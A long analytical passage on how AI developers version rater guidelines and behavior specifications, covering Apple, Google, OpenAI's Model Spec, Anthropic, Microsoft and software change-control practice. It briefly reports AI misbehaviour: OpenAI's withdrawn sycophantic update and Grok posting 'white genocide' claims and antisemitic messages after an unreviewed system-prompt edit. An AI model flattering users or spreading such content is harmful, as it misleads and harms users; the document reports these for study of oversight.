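OpenAI published accounts of the sycophantic update and the goblins, but developers seldom publish anything about ordinary edits to their rater instructions. Most of what outsiders know about those edits comes from leaked documents, raters who talk to journalists, and the statements companies issue in response. A leaked guideline shows the exact wording, but only of the edition that leaked. Raters can describe how an edit reached them, but rarely who ordered it or why. The company knows the reasons but may not want to give them.

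### Apple's guidelines in 2024 and 2025

In September 2025 the news outlet Politico compared two sets of guidelines for people who rate the answers of Apple's AI models. About 200 of these raters worked in Barcelona for TransPerfect, a translation company that also labels data. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, raters used the first set from 2024 until early 2025, and Apple issued the second in March 2025. MobileSyrup (2025) notes that this was shortly after Donald Trump returned to office. AppleInsider, which found Politico's article slanted, listed the guideline edits it could find in the article. The three accounts together give this comparison.

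| Subject | 2024 to early 2025 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerance | A section that treated it as harmful | Section gone; a note says that discrimination is harmful |
| Systemic racism | Included | Gone |
| List of sensitive topics | LGBTQ+ rights, gun control, disputed territories in general | Also diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan |
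| The word "radical" in a political context | Classed as discriminatory | Classed as inflammatory |
| Mentions of Trump | 3 | 11, with more detail for raters but no change in how the model should treat him |

All three outlets relied on Politico's description of the leaked documents, but their accounts differ in some details. For example, 9to5Mac reports that a section on systemic racism was removed, while AppleInsider reports that only a mention of it was removed.

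Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false". It said it evaluates its models on a set of topics, some of them sensitive, that it updates regularly. It did not deny the specific edits. Phil Shawe, TransPerfect's president and co-chief executive, also rejected Politico's claims, without saying which ones. He said TransPerfect had received more than 70 guideline updates over the past year and that "none of these changed any policy".

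AppleInsider sides with the companies, arguing that Apple was keeping its list of topics current, as such a document is meant to be, and that a change in guidelines is not a change in policy. Guidelines and policy do differ, but this is a weaker defense of Apple than AppleInsider supposes, because by its own account raters must watch the model's answers on topics marked controversial closely and look for more consideration, context and evidence.

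Suppose a user asks whether a vaccine causes autism. Answer A is "No", followed by a sentence on the large studies that found no link. Answer B reaches the same conclusion after three paragraphs on where the worry came from. A rater may well prefer A for being direct, but has a reason to prefer B once vaccines are added to the list of sensitive topics. The policy of treating sensitive topics with care has not changed, but the label has flipped, and training on enough such labels would make the model's answers on vaccines longer and more guarded. Shawe's statement could therefore be true even if Apple's model changed. But if raters had already been treating vaccines as sensitive, adding them to the list would have changed very little.

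### What record would settle the dispute?

Politico and the companies disagreed about several things, and each needs its own evidence. Dated copies of every edition would settle what changed and when. Politico had two editions, and comparing them shows only the net difference. With some 70 updates in a year, the edits could have been made in one revision or a dozen, and some might predate the election. An edit from the summer of 2024 would be hard to explain as a concession to the president, because the election had not yet happened.

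Apple's motive is harder to establish. The most useful evidence would be the original request for each edit, with its date, author and stated reason. A rater's question from 2024 about how to score answers on vaccines would support Apple's account, while a request from its government-affairs staff would count against it. The stated reason could be false, since someone who wants to please a politician can write "routine refresh of topics", but a reason recorded before the controversy is still better evidence than a press statement issued afterwards.

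To judge whether policy changed, an investigator would also need dated editions of the internal policy that the guidelines are supposed to carry out. Apple pointed Politico to its four Responsible AI principles, which are too broad to decide whether "radical" is discriminatory or inflammatory. Whether the edits affected the model depends on whether they changed the raters' labels. Parallel labeling, in which raters score the same answers under both editions of the guidelines, could still test this if Apple has kept the answers and both texts. Apple could show all of this to an outside auditor without publishing it.

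### From developer to vendor to rater

In the Apple case, at least three parties handled the instructions: Apple wrote them, TransPerfect received them, and raters in Barcelona applied them. AppleInsider reports that the raters were not supposed to know that Apple was the client, although they could guess. A rater in that position can't directly ask the author of a rule what it means, so both the question and the answer have to go through the vendor.

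Other developers have longer chains. Google uses several vendors at once for its AI work. The Nation (2025) reports an informed guess, from a person who works with raters at the vendor GlobalLogic, of up to 12,000 workers across seven to ten contractors. The actual number is not public. At OpenAI, contractors may come through one firm that supplies raters and another that recruits them.

The guidelines can split into different versions at each handover. A vendor may translate them, shorten them into training slides or add its own rules. Two vendors may apply the same edit on different days. A team leader may answer a question for one group of raters but not the others. Changing vendors is another risk. In Data Workers' Inquiry, a worker who did outsourced data work for Apple writes that the client plays outsourcing companies off against one another to get lower prices. A vendor that wins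 a contract this way would presumably receive the current document, but perhaps not the hundreds of small clarifications that the previous vendor's raters had learned.

Delay alone can have a large effect when updates are frequent. Seventy updates a year is one every 5.2 days. If a new edition takes $L$ days to reach the raters, and they work at a steady pace, the share of labels they make under an outdated edition is

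$$\frac{L}{5.2}$$

If raters start using each new edition one day late, they make 19% of labels under the old text, and if they start three days late, they make 58% under it. These delays are invented, and the real share at TransPerfect was probably lower, since the 70 updates may have covered several projects and many may have been trivial. Still, a developer that matches labels to editions by the day it sent each edition out, rather than the day raters began using it, would assign many labels to the wrong text.

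Raters' own accounts are consistent with this. Futurism, citing the Guardian's interviews with people who rate Google's AI through GlobalLogic, reports that many had to cope with rapidly changing guidelines and tight deadlines. One rater said they had no idea how their work was being used. A rater who doesn't know what a rule is for has little to guide their labeling when the rule is unclear or has just changed. The interviews don't establish how often the guidelines changed or how much label quality declined.

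### OpenAI's contractors

Two reports from September 2026 by Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media combine leaked OpenAI documents with workers' accounts. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of answers. According to one leaked instruction guide, answers should be accurate and helpful, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as a person.

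If the word "appropriately" were removed, raters could reasonably rank a gushing answer above a plain one, and OpenAI would again be rewarding the behavior it had to withdraw in April 2025. The written summary of the user's request could help trace the effect of such an edit. If two raters disagree, their summaries show whether they understood the prompt differently or applied the guide differently.

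The guides also require contractors to escalate tasks that raise possible safety concerns or contain personal information. Escalated tasks probably drop out of normal rating. If so, broadening this instruction would remove a whole class of conversations from the training data, and someone checking only the criteria for a good answer would not notice.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) shows how OpenAI's projects check compliance. According to one internal document, the projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, some of whom review the work of others. The reviewers have their own instructions. They must not use AI or AI detectors, should judge the overall pattern of someone's work, and must not tell the person why they suspect AI use. The signs they look for include repetitive wording, heavy use of em dashes and very fast work.

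The evidence so far comes from leaked documents, but two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about OpenAI projects also said that people had been removed for breaking the rule against using AI. Two of the three had worked for Mercor, a company that supplies expert raters, and Mercor confirmed that it removes anyone it catches. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) names another company in the chain, Crossing Hurdles, which has recruited people for Project Lily.

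A change to the reviewers' guide can alter the training data even when the raters' guide stays the same. If OpenAI or a vendor tells reviewers to be more suspicious of fast work, the dataset may lose labels from quick raters, including those who are quick because they know the subject. An audit trail that covers only the text raters see would not record the cause. Because reviewers keep part of their instructions secret from raters, the two documents also need separate version numbers.

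Most of the checks Cox describes test whether a human did the work, not whether that person followed the current edition of the guide. A contractor who pastes a task into a chatbot returns a label that reflects the chatbot's preferences and whatever part of the guide was pasted with the task. Another contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. A version tag on these labels would name an edition that the contractors had not followed.

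Contractors also use Slack channels to ask one another for advice, often by posting an example with the question "Is this AI?" InstructGPT's labelers had a chat room too, but they could ask the researchers questions there. When contractors answer each other, they can develop conventions that nobody at the developer has approved or even seen.

### Mercor's advice on numbering instructions

Mercor's guide for clients, *Writing great instructions*, warns against keeping clarifications only in Slack, because newcomers then struggle to catch up. It suggests a "clarification tracker", a shared spreadsheet that lists each question and its outcome. Mercor says this is the approach it sees most often. Annotators can add questions to the spreadsheet or submit them through a form, and the vendor and client then discuss them.

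Mercor also "highly" recommends numbering editions of the guidelines with major and minor versions, such as 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, instead of editing a single shared document indefinitely. Each completed task should then be labeled with the version the rater followed. Otherwise, Mercor warns, a developer may train on data that no longer matches the rules, and a reviewer may penalize a rater for work that was correct under the rules at the time.

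A change in instructions can make a correct label look like an error. Suppose version 2.1 lets raters reward a joke in an answer about taxes and version 2.2 forbids it. A reviewer working from 2.2 checks a label made the day before under 2.1 and marks it as an error. The rater's score drops, and if the vendor removes people with low scores, it may lose someone who followed the instructions exactly. The developer sees a rise in rater errors and may respond by clarifying the instructions again.

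Mercor says that some clients keep a change log at the bottom of the document while others save a separate copy of each version. Nobody can recover the old rule from a log entry such as "clarified the rule on humor," so a team that keeps only a log lacks a full audit trail. Separate copies preserve the wording but leave readers to find the differences themselves, and keeping a log as well takes little extra work.

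The advice does not explain how to tell a major change from a minor one. The length of a change is a poor guide, because rearranging a policy without altering its meaning changed some LLM judges' verdicts. It would make more sense to call a change major if it is likely to change labels, but a team can't be sure of that until it has tried the new text on some items.

This is a vendor's recommendation, so it is weak evidence of common practice. If anything, Mercor's remark that it is tempting to keep editing the same document suggests that many clients do so. Mercor supplies contractors for OpenAI's projects, but OpenAI may not follow its advice on them.

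### Google's two kinds of raters

Google keeps the guidelines for its AI raters confidential but publishes those for the people who rate its search results. The search manual is the best public example of what a dated record of rater instructions makes possible. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, puts the number of search raters at about 16,000, all employed by outside vendors. They read the manual, take a test on it, and then score a page's quality and how well it meets the searcher's need. The manual's current edition, from September 2025, has 182 pages.

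Google did not always publish its rater manual, and copies leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012. In 2013 Google released a 43-page abridgment of the manual, which was then 161 pages long, and in November 2015 it published the whole document. The last item on the contents page of a 2025 edition is an appendix titled "Guideline Change Log" (Google, 2025).

Google's change log for its rater guidelines gives little detail. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines with a focus on spam* reproduces the entries for January 2025. They list updates to the sections on low-quality pages to match Google's spam policies more closely, more guidance on unusual readings of a query, and "minor changes throughout". Rijo describes the same edition as 11 pages longer than the last, with the manual's first definition of generative AI and a rule that allows raters to give the lowest grade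 to machine-made pages that add little. None of the log entries refers to AI. The entry on minor changes includes "updated rating ranges" alongside typos, so a reader of the log cannot tell whether the changes to the ratings were trivial.

The log for September 2025 lists updated definitions of "Your Money or Your Life" topics, such as health and finance, where raters must apply the strictest standard of page quality. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* quotes Google calling this a "minor update". Apple made the same kind of edit when it added vaccines and elections to its list of sensitive topics, since both edits change which subjects get special treatment. With Google's edit, unlike Apple's, anyone who doubts the company's description can compare the two editions.

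In September 2019 the search consultant Marie Haynes noticed a new edition of Google's rater guidelines, and Search Engine Land's *Change log* compared its passages with those of the May edition. The new edition put more emphasis on checking news sources and broadened the grounds for giving the lowest rating to content that may spread hate. The May edition survives outside Google's control because a committee of the US House of Representatives holds Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2019) in its records. Google (2023) later announced another revision and said that it involved no "major or foundational shifts". TransPerfect would go on to make much the same claim about Apple's guidelines, but outsiders could test Google's claim because they had the texts.

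Publishing the manual also makes it easier to game, because website owners read it to learn what raters reward. Google has accepted this risk for search since 2015. A chatbot developer might worry more, because some readers would want to get around its safety rules. That would justify withholding some chapters, but not the dates of every edit.

In its 2023 notice, Google said that search ratings "don't directly influence ranking", and it told the Guardian, as Futurism reports, that ratings of its AI answers do not directly affect its algorithms or models. Evidence about search shows that ratings do influence ranking indirectly. According to 2023 court testimony by Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, cited by Rijo, Google pools the ratings into a measure called information satisfaction. The measure runs from 0 to 100, and losing all of Wikipedia would lower it by about half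 a point. Google also uses raters to compare results with and without a proposed change. It ran 124,942 of these comparisons in 2023, alongside other tests, and made 4,781 changes to search that year. Court records also show that Google's ranking systems are trained partly on the ratings.

Individual ratings do not change a page's ranking, but together they influence which changes Google makes. Ratings could influence its AI indirectly too, as InstructGPT's labels affected the model through a reward model. Google's reply does not specify whether GlobalLogic's ratings are used to train its models, evaluate them, or both. Even if the ratings are used only for evaluation, an edit to the guidelines may decide whether Google releases a new model, for example if the model wins 51% of comparisons under one edition and 49% under the next.

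Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes leaked 2023 instructions for rating Bard, the forerunner of Gemini. In them, Google told raters to rely in some cases on what they knew or a quick web search, and that a rigorous fact check was unnecessary. In one training example, raters had to judge Bard's advice on dosages of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. If Google wanted the ratings as evidence of accuracy, in Coyne's sense, the instruction on fact checking undermined them. Outsiders can't trace later changes to that instruction as they can with a passage in the search manual.

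### What outsiders cannot trace

The search manual's change log gives no reasons or names, and the public editions don't show when each vendor's raters switched to a new text or which ratings they made under the old one. For the AI guidelines of Apple, Google and OpenAI, outsiders also lack the sequence of editions. They don't know who can approve an edit, whether different vendors receive the same wording, whether anyone compares labels before and after an edit, or whether old labels stay in the training data when a rule changes. Published behavior specifications don't fill these gaps because they leave out the raters' instructions.

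More leaks would help only to a limited extent. A rater in Barcelona can copy both editions of a document and describe the week when one replaced the other, but cannot know which labels went into training or which version of Apple's model was trained on them. Apple has that record, if it exists.

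## How are published behavior specifications versioned and reviewed?

Apple, Google and OpenAI keep the instructions for their AI raters private, but several developers publish behavior specifications that rater instructions are supposed to follow. Successive editions of these specifications show how a company handles changes to them. OpenAI's Model Spec is the best-documented case.

### Who can change the Model Spec?

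According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final update. Dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and many more give input, from research and engineering to the legal and communications teams. OpenAI reports that these contributors can often reach consensus once someone has written the tradeoff down precisely. The article doesn't name the approvers, give a rule for resolving their disagreements, or mention any test that new wording must pass first.

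Most updates start from one of four things:

- Members of the public report confusing passages or odd behavior.
- Staff find problems during development, such as a sentence that two reasonable readers interpret differently.
- OpenAI changes one of its safety or behavior policies.
- A new product or ability needs rules, as autonomous agents did.

OpenAI has also asked for opinions more systematically, through pilot studies. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules, and the early results led to some changes.

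OpenAI calls much of the writing of the Spec "translation", in which staff simplify existing internal work on behavior and safety and make it more consistent. A rule may therefore have guided training, and perhaps raters, for some time before it appears in the public version.

### Dated versions and release notes

Each edition of the Spec carries a date. OpenAI keeps the source text in a public GitHub repository, with an archive of every version released from February 12, 2025 onward. The archive does not include the first edition, from May 2024. In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it would stop writing a blog post for every update. It describes later updates briefly in its *Model Release Notes*, a running log on its help site.

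| Edition | Main changes, as OpenAI described them |
|---|---|
| February 12, 2025 | More emphasis on intellectual freedom; a section meant to cover every reason for refusing a request |
| September 12, 2025 | Top authority level renamed "Root" and placed above "System"; new rules for agents, including one on side effects |
| October 27, 2025 | Self-harm section extended to delusions and mania; new root-level section on users' ties to other people |
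| December 18, 2025 | New principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 18, 2026 | More on teenagers' relationships with the model; handling of false premises; new section on capabilities and limits |
| October 29, 2026 | Whole document reorganized around five values |

The repository does not show how OpenAI drafted the text. In October 2025 its history contained only three commits, or recorded saves, so each must have combined many edits. Outsiders have the dates and earlier wording that an audit trail requires, and can compare releases word for word. An audit trail also requires names and reasons, but outsiders can't see who proposed a sentence or what the reviewers objected to, and they know only some of the reasons for the changes.

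In its release note of August 18, 2026, OpenAI wrote that the update "removes outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models", which gives a reason but does not identify the passages. One of them may have been a rule OpenAI had discussed in March, which advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard questions that need calculation. Newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. If a rater guideline still rewarded visible working because of that rule, its owner would have to compare the old and new editions to find out whether the rule was gone.

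The same note says the update "clarifies" how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. A reader can't tell from this whether the model should now correct users more firmly, more gently or as before when they wrongly assume, for example, that Einstein failed mathematics at school. The September 2025 note was more informative, because OpenAI explained in it that Platform and System had previously had equal authority and that the renamed Root level now outranked System.

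### One rule in two editions

A later revision is a better example because it changed how binding a rule is. OpenAI gives each section of the Spec an authority level. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. A user-level rule is a default that users and developers (here, companies building products on OpenAI's model) can explicitly override. Cues in the context can also override a guideline.

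The rule concerns side effects, such as deleting a file, sending an email or spending money. In the October 27, 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) placed the section "Control and communicate side effects" at root level. The section required the model to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and keep its actions in proportion to the goal. In one example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The approved answer offers to list the newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

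*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's changelog for the October 29, 2026 edition: "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle." One clause kept its root-level status. It requires the model to treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. The 2025 edition had a very similar sentence.

In its 2026 release note on the update, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI wrote only that the new edition "revises guidance on controlling and communicating side effects". It did not mention that users and developers can now switch off a rule that nobody could switch off before. OpenAI does sometimes include this information, as in October 2025, when its note described the section on ties to other people as "root-level". Neither the 2026 note nor the changelog line gives a reason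 for the rule's demotion, though the note refers readers to a blog post for the rationale behind the update.

The demotion may not change anything in practice. Mowshowitz regrets it, but reports an assessment by Opus, an Anthropic AI model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. The 2025 text partly supports this reading, since it let a user and the model agree in advance on which side effects were acceptable.

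The two editions could still differ on blanket instructions. For example, an email app's developer might tell the model to delete whatever the user mentions and never to worry about side effects. Under the 2025 edition, that instruction conflicted with a root-level duty, so the model had grounds to archive the emails and ask first. Under the 2026 edition, it looks like an explicit override of a default, although other parts of the Spec might still restrain the model. A rater comparing an answer that deletes at once with one that archives and asks might choose differently under the two editions. If OpenAI's rater guidelines cover such cases, someone has to notice the duty's new authority level and decide whether to change the guidelines.

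### The reorganization of October 2026

The side-effects edit was a small part of a very large revision in which OpenAI rearranged the Spec around five values: faithfulness to what people intend (which it calls the foundation), minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and taking care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists a new subsection on using context, such as past conversations and memories, to understand what people intend. Mowshowitz describes another new section, which requires the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report signs that it is misaligned.

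Mowshowitz worked from a document made to show the differences between the editions, and judged the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Even with such a document, a real change of policy is easy to miss among the harmless ones. OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" throughout, which alters many sentences without necessarily changing what they require. Comparison software can also show a moved passage as one deletion and one insertion. OpenAI could have released the renaming as a separate edition, so that the next comparison would show mostly changes in substance.

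The update also removed most of what OpenAI called detailed style guidance, including the user-level sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious", although some of their content survives elsewhere. Mowshowitz disputes the label, arguing that loving humanity is not a matter of style. A reader who trusted OpenAI's label would have had little reason to look for the change.

Training can still reward a style after the style rules are removed from the Spec. The Project Lily guide, which leaked in September 2026, contained instructions for OpenAI's contractors on how warm and natural an answer should be. If OpenAI still uses instructions like these, decisions about style that the public could once follow in the Spec are now made in private documents.

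Guideline writers may also have to settle more of the difficult cases. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do when values conflict. In March OpenAI had set itself the higher standard of using examples that usually sit near an important decision boundary.

### Why the Spec's history is not the guidelines' history

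OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behavior "somewhere around 0-3 months ahead of the present", so the document is partly a description of current models and partly a target. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI again acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Training may lag behind an update, teach something unintended, or fail to cover a rare situation.

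Matching a model to an edition is difficult because training can lag behind publication. OpenAI released three editions between September 12 and December 18, 2025. If training takes three months to catch up, a model in use on December 18 might have matched only the September edition, even though two newer ones were out. The October 2025 Spec required the model to follow the version it was trained on and ignore earlier and later ones, so an outsider needs to know that version to judge whether an answer broke the rules. OpenAI did not name an edition in its release note for GPT-6.2, dated November 17, 2026, 19 days after the new Spec was published.

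OpenAI can also change a model without changing the Spec, or change the Spec without changing a model. On the day it published the reorganized Spec, it released an update that made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for ChatGPT users on the free plan or the cheap Go plan. It did not change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans, even though the Spec had changed.

The Spec also leaves out detail on purpose. OpenAI writes that it is not a complete account of "every internal policy distinction", and in the October 2025 edition it described the public text as possibly incomplete but "fully consistent with our intended model behavior". Two quite different rater guidelines can both be consistent with one public rule, so a guideline can change without any change to the Spec. For example, under the Spec's rule against flattery, one edition of a guideline might require raters to mark down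 praise that isn't specific to the user's work, and the next might require them to mark down any praise in the opening sentence. An answer that begins with precise, deserved praise would do well under the first edition and badly under the second.

Update counts support the same conclusion. OpenAI's announcements describe five editions of the Spec in the 412 days from September 12, 2025 to October 29, 2026. TransPerfect received more than 70 guideline updates for Apple's raters in about a year. This comparison is only weak evidence because the companies and documents differ. But if OpenAI revises its rater guides anywhere near as often, most of those edits have no counterpart in the Spec's public history.

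### Anthropic and Microsoft

Developers have no common standard for behavior specifications. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note that little independent guidance exists on how to write one, and offer their own.

In May 2023, Anthropic published the first constitution for its model Claude, a list of principles from sources as varied as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In March 2024, Anthropic mentioned in the document accompanying Claude 3 that it had added a principle on disability rights. Someone who looked only for new editions of the constitution could have missed this change.

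In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long essay that explains its reasons to the model. Anthropic said it expected to revise the essay but did not commit to a schedule. It also said it had consulted outside experts and asked earlier Claude models for comments. Mowshowitz, writing in November 2026, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action.

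OpenAI regards people as the Spec's main audience, while Anthropic wrote the 2026 constitution primarily for Claude and uses it in training. Rewording a sentence for style is therefore riskier in the constitution, since the model may learn from the exact words. Anthropic also gives the constitution final authority over any more specific guideline or training reward that conflicts with it. Its staff can check any edit to a guideline against the constitution, but outsiders can't because they don't have the guidelines.

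Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Publishing the draft before training on it lets Microsoft correct the text without retraining a model.

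### The Grok edit that bypassed review

A company can have a review procedure and still fail to enforce it. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. The next day, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person, whom xAI did not name, had circumvented the company's existing review process for prompt changes.

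xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and to have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock. The second promise addresses the cause most directly. If one employee can put a new text into use alone, a rule requiring review depends on that employee's cooperation.

A system prompt takes effect without training, so users saw the results within hours. An unauthorized line in a rater guideline would be harder to catch because it would first slightly change the labels in a private dataset. The changed behavior might appear only in a later model, mixed with the effects of many other changes.

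Because xAI published Grok's prompts, outsiders could see in July 2025 that it had added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the instruction after Grok posted antisemitic messages, but later blamed the episode on an update to other code, which it said had brought outdated instructions back into use. A published prompt is reliable evidence only if it matches everything the running system receives.

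### Should developers publish every version?

Mowshowitz points out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a review of the first edition, that publishing a specification lets people tell whether the developer intended a strange answer and whether the developer has met its own standard. These benefits exist even if the specification is bad.

Keeping old editions public also lets people judge a model by the rules in force when its developer trained it and check a company's claims about a revision. Without the 2025 edition, nobody outside OpenAI could have confirmed that the side-effects rule used to be at root level. OpenAI also argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". This is true of rules that appear in the Spec, but not of distinctions that exist only in a rater guideline.

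Publication is voluntary, so a developer could release ten editions and keep the eleventh secret. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI commits to giving people "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behavior, mainly through the Spec, and to disclosing more when it significantly adapts behavior by other means, such as system messages. OpenAI can revise this commitment, which does not include publishing every version. The archive still offers some protection. OpenAI has placed the Spec in the public domain, so anyone may keep and republish old editions, and a long gap after years of dated releases would be noticeable.

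Another objection is that a model used only by a company's own staff might write code or help with research under rules that nobody outside the company has seen, including rules that favor the company's interests. OpenAI partly addresses this with its "red-line principles", such as keeping humanity in control of AI, which apply "across all deployments of our models". Mowshowitz found them unchanged in October 2026. But OpenAI's commitment to transparency applies only to its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Anthropic states that its constitution is for its mainline, general-access models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it. A developer could make the rules for internal models clearer by stating which edition governs each model its staff use, and with what exceptions.

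Frequent revision can also leave people without a stable standard. A company that builds a product around one edition may find the defaults changed two months later. Testers may end up scoring an old model against new rules, as Guo and Wolfe (2026) acknowledge of their own results in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. One of OpenAI's three criteria for success is that the Spec can evolve without becoming an "unstable moving target".

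This is a better argument against careless editing than against publishing. If a developer revised in private, the standard would change just as much, but fewer people would know. Dating each edition also helps, because a tester or customer can cite one and keep using it as a reference. Publishing less often makes each revision harder to review, because edits accumulate. The reorganized Spec came 72 days after the previous edition, and the revision was already too large for most readers to check line by line.

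## What can be taken from software change control?

Software teams also work with texts that are too long to check line by line, and a small mistake in one can reach millions of users. Their procedures cover both code and configuration, the settings that control how a program runs. Configuration resembles annotation guidelines because someone can change it without changing the program. According to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from Google's books on running large services, new program versions and new configurations trigger most of the company's incidents.

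*Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated in October 2019, describes a nine-step change control procedure for US federal agencies. Someone requests a change and records the request. The team decides whether the change needs control, analyzes its likely effects, tests it and gets approval, usually from a board. Staff then make the change, verify that it was implemented correctly and close the request.

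For guidelines, verification would be the easiest step to forget. Raters may not read a new edition, so the owner might ask each vendor for a few labels that only the new text would produce. NIST also calls for technical limits on who can make a change, because otherwise people can bypass the process, as someone at xAI did with Grok's prompt. Vendors and raters would therefore get a read-only copy.

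### Version control and review

A version control system stores every saved version of a text with its author, date and a short explanation, and shows the differences between any two versions line by line. Guidelines work best in this system as plain text, with each rule on its own line. Each rule also needs a permanent number, so that a reviewer can still recognize rule 7 after it moves to another chapter.

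Google's *Release Engineering* describes keeping configuration in the same repository as code, under a strict review requirement. One of its methods often leaves a gap between the approved settings and those in use, because a running program picks up new settings only when someone updates it. Raters who work from a saved copy of the guidelines create the same gap. In *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, a Bloomberg guide, Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020) therefore tell annotators never to store local copies, and put the effective date in the guidelines' title and file name.

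They also recommend that one person own the text and others review it. The owner circulates a clarification to everyone responsible for the project before raters see it. A change that invalidates earlier labels needs explicit approval from all of them. Reviewers could also label a few items using only the new text, since the author already knows what each sentence is supposed to mean.

A log should help readers find the edits that matter. NIST's guide has a table that marks each edit as "Editorial" or "Substantive", with its date and page. Replacing "Suggested" with "Potential" in a heading is marked as substantive. The table does not list authors and rarely includes a reason.

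Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates grammar across languages, keeps a log called *Guidelines Changes* that separates amendments, which reverse an earlier policy, from clarifications, which resolve an ambiguity. When the project moved to the second major version of its guidelines, it published its reasons for the changes it made and for some it rejected. A record of rejected changes is useful because the next person to propose one can see why it was turned down.

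### What should a version number promise?

*Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* specifies three-part version numbers for software releases. A compatible bug fix turns version 4.2.0 into 4.2.1, a compatible addition turns it into 4.3.0, and an incompatible change turns it into 5.0.0. Developers must first declare which features other programs may rely on, because otherwise no one can tell whether a change is incompatible.

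The people who train reward models rely on old labels still being correct. A version number for guidelines could be based on that:

- **Major:** some labels made under the old text would be wrong under the new one.
- **Minor:** raters get something extra, such as a new field to fill in, and every old label stands.
- **Patch:** the wording improves and no label should change.

This matches the distinction that Tseng and colleagues draw, and it defines Mercor's major and minor editions. A rule for a case the guidelines never covered may be a major change, even though it looks minor. If raters had been scoring questions about sick pets by their own judgment, some of their labels will contradict the first rule on pets.

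Datasets need their own version numbers. *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) adapts the three-part scheme to data and bases it on changes in structure, so correcting errors counts only as a patch. Under this scheme, an edit that reversed a thousand preferences without adding a field could also count as a patch.

Some teams avoid incompatible edits altogether. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019) revised its labeling scheme partway through, but only in ways that kept earlier work usable, typically by merging detailed labels into broader ones. A program can change both "essential" and "useful" to "good", but it can't tell which items labeled "good" were originally "essential".

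SemVer also forbids altering a released version, so even a correction gets a new number. This matters particularly for guidelines because thousands of labels may already carry the old number. If someone rewrites edition 4.2.0 without renumbering it, those labels will point to a text the raters never saw.

*Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation* (Greene, 2021), an Adobe scorecard for comparing annotation vendors, gives its top grade to semantic versioning of instructions. It rates a linear version number with a change log "good" and unilateral changes by the vendor "unacceptable". For data delivery, the top grade requires each label to come with the version of the instructions used to produce it. Greene based the grades on practices Adobe had seen among vendors, so at least one vendor was apparently doing this by 2021.

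### Testing an edit and releasing it gradually

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, fixed set of important cases and past failures, to be run automatically whenever the model or a prompt template changes. The tests check for problems such as weakened refusals and new factual errors, and don't require the model's output to match earlier text exactly. A guideline team could keep a fixed set of answer pairs in the same way. An LLM judge can score them after every edit, whereas human raters would have to be paid for their time.

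Software can also write some of the tests. *PromptPex* (2025) extracts the requirements in a prompt and generates tests for each. Its tests drew more invalid outputs from the models than a simpler generator's tests did, across 22 benchmark prompts and four models. Such a tool, applied to a rubric, might reveal a rule that no item in the frozen set tests.

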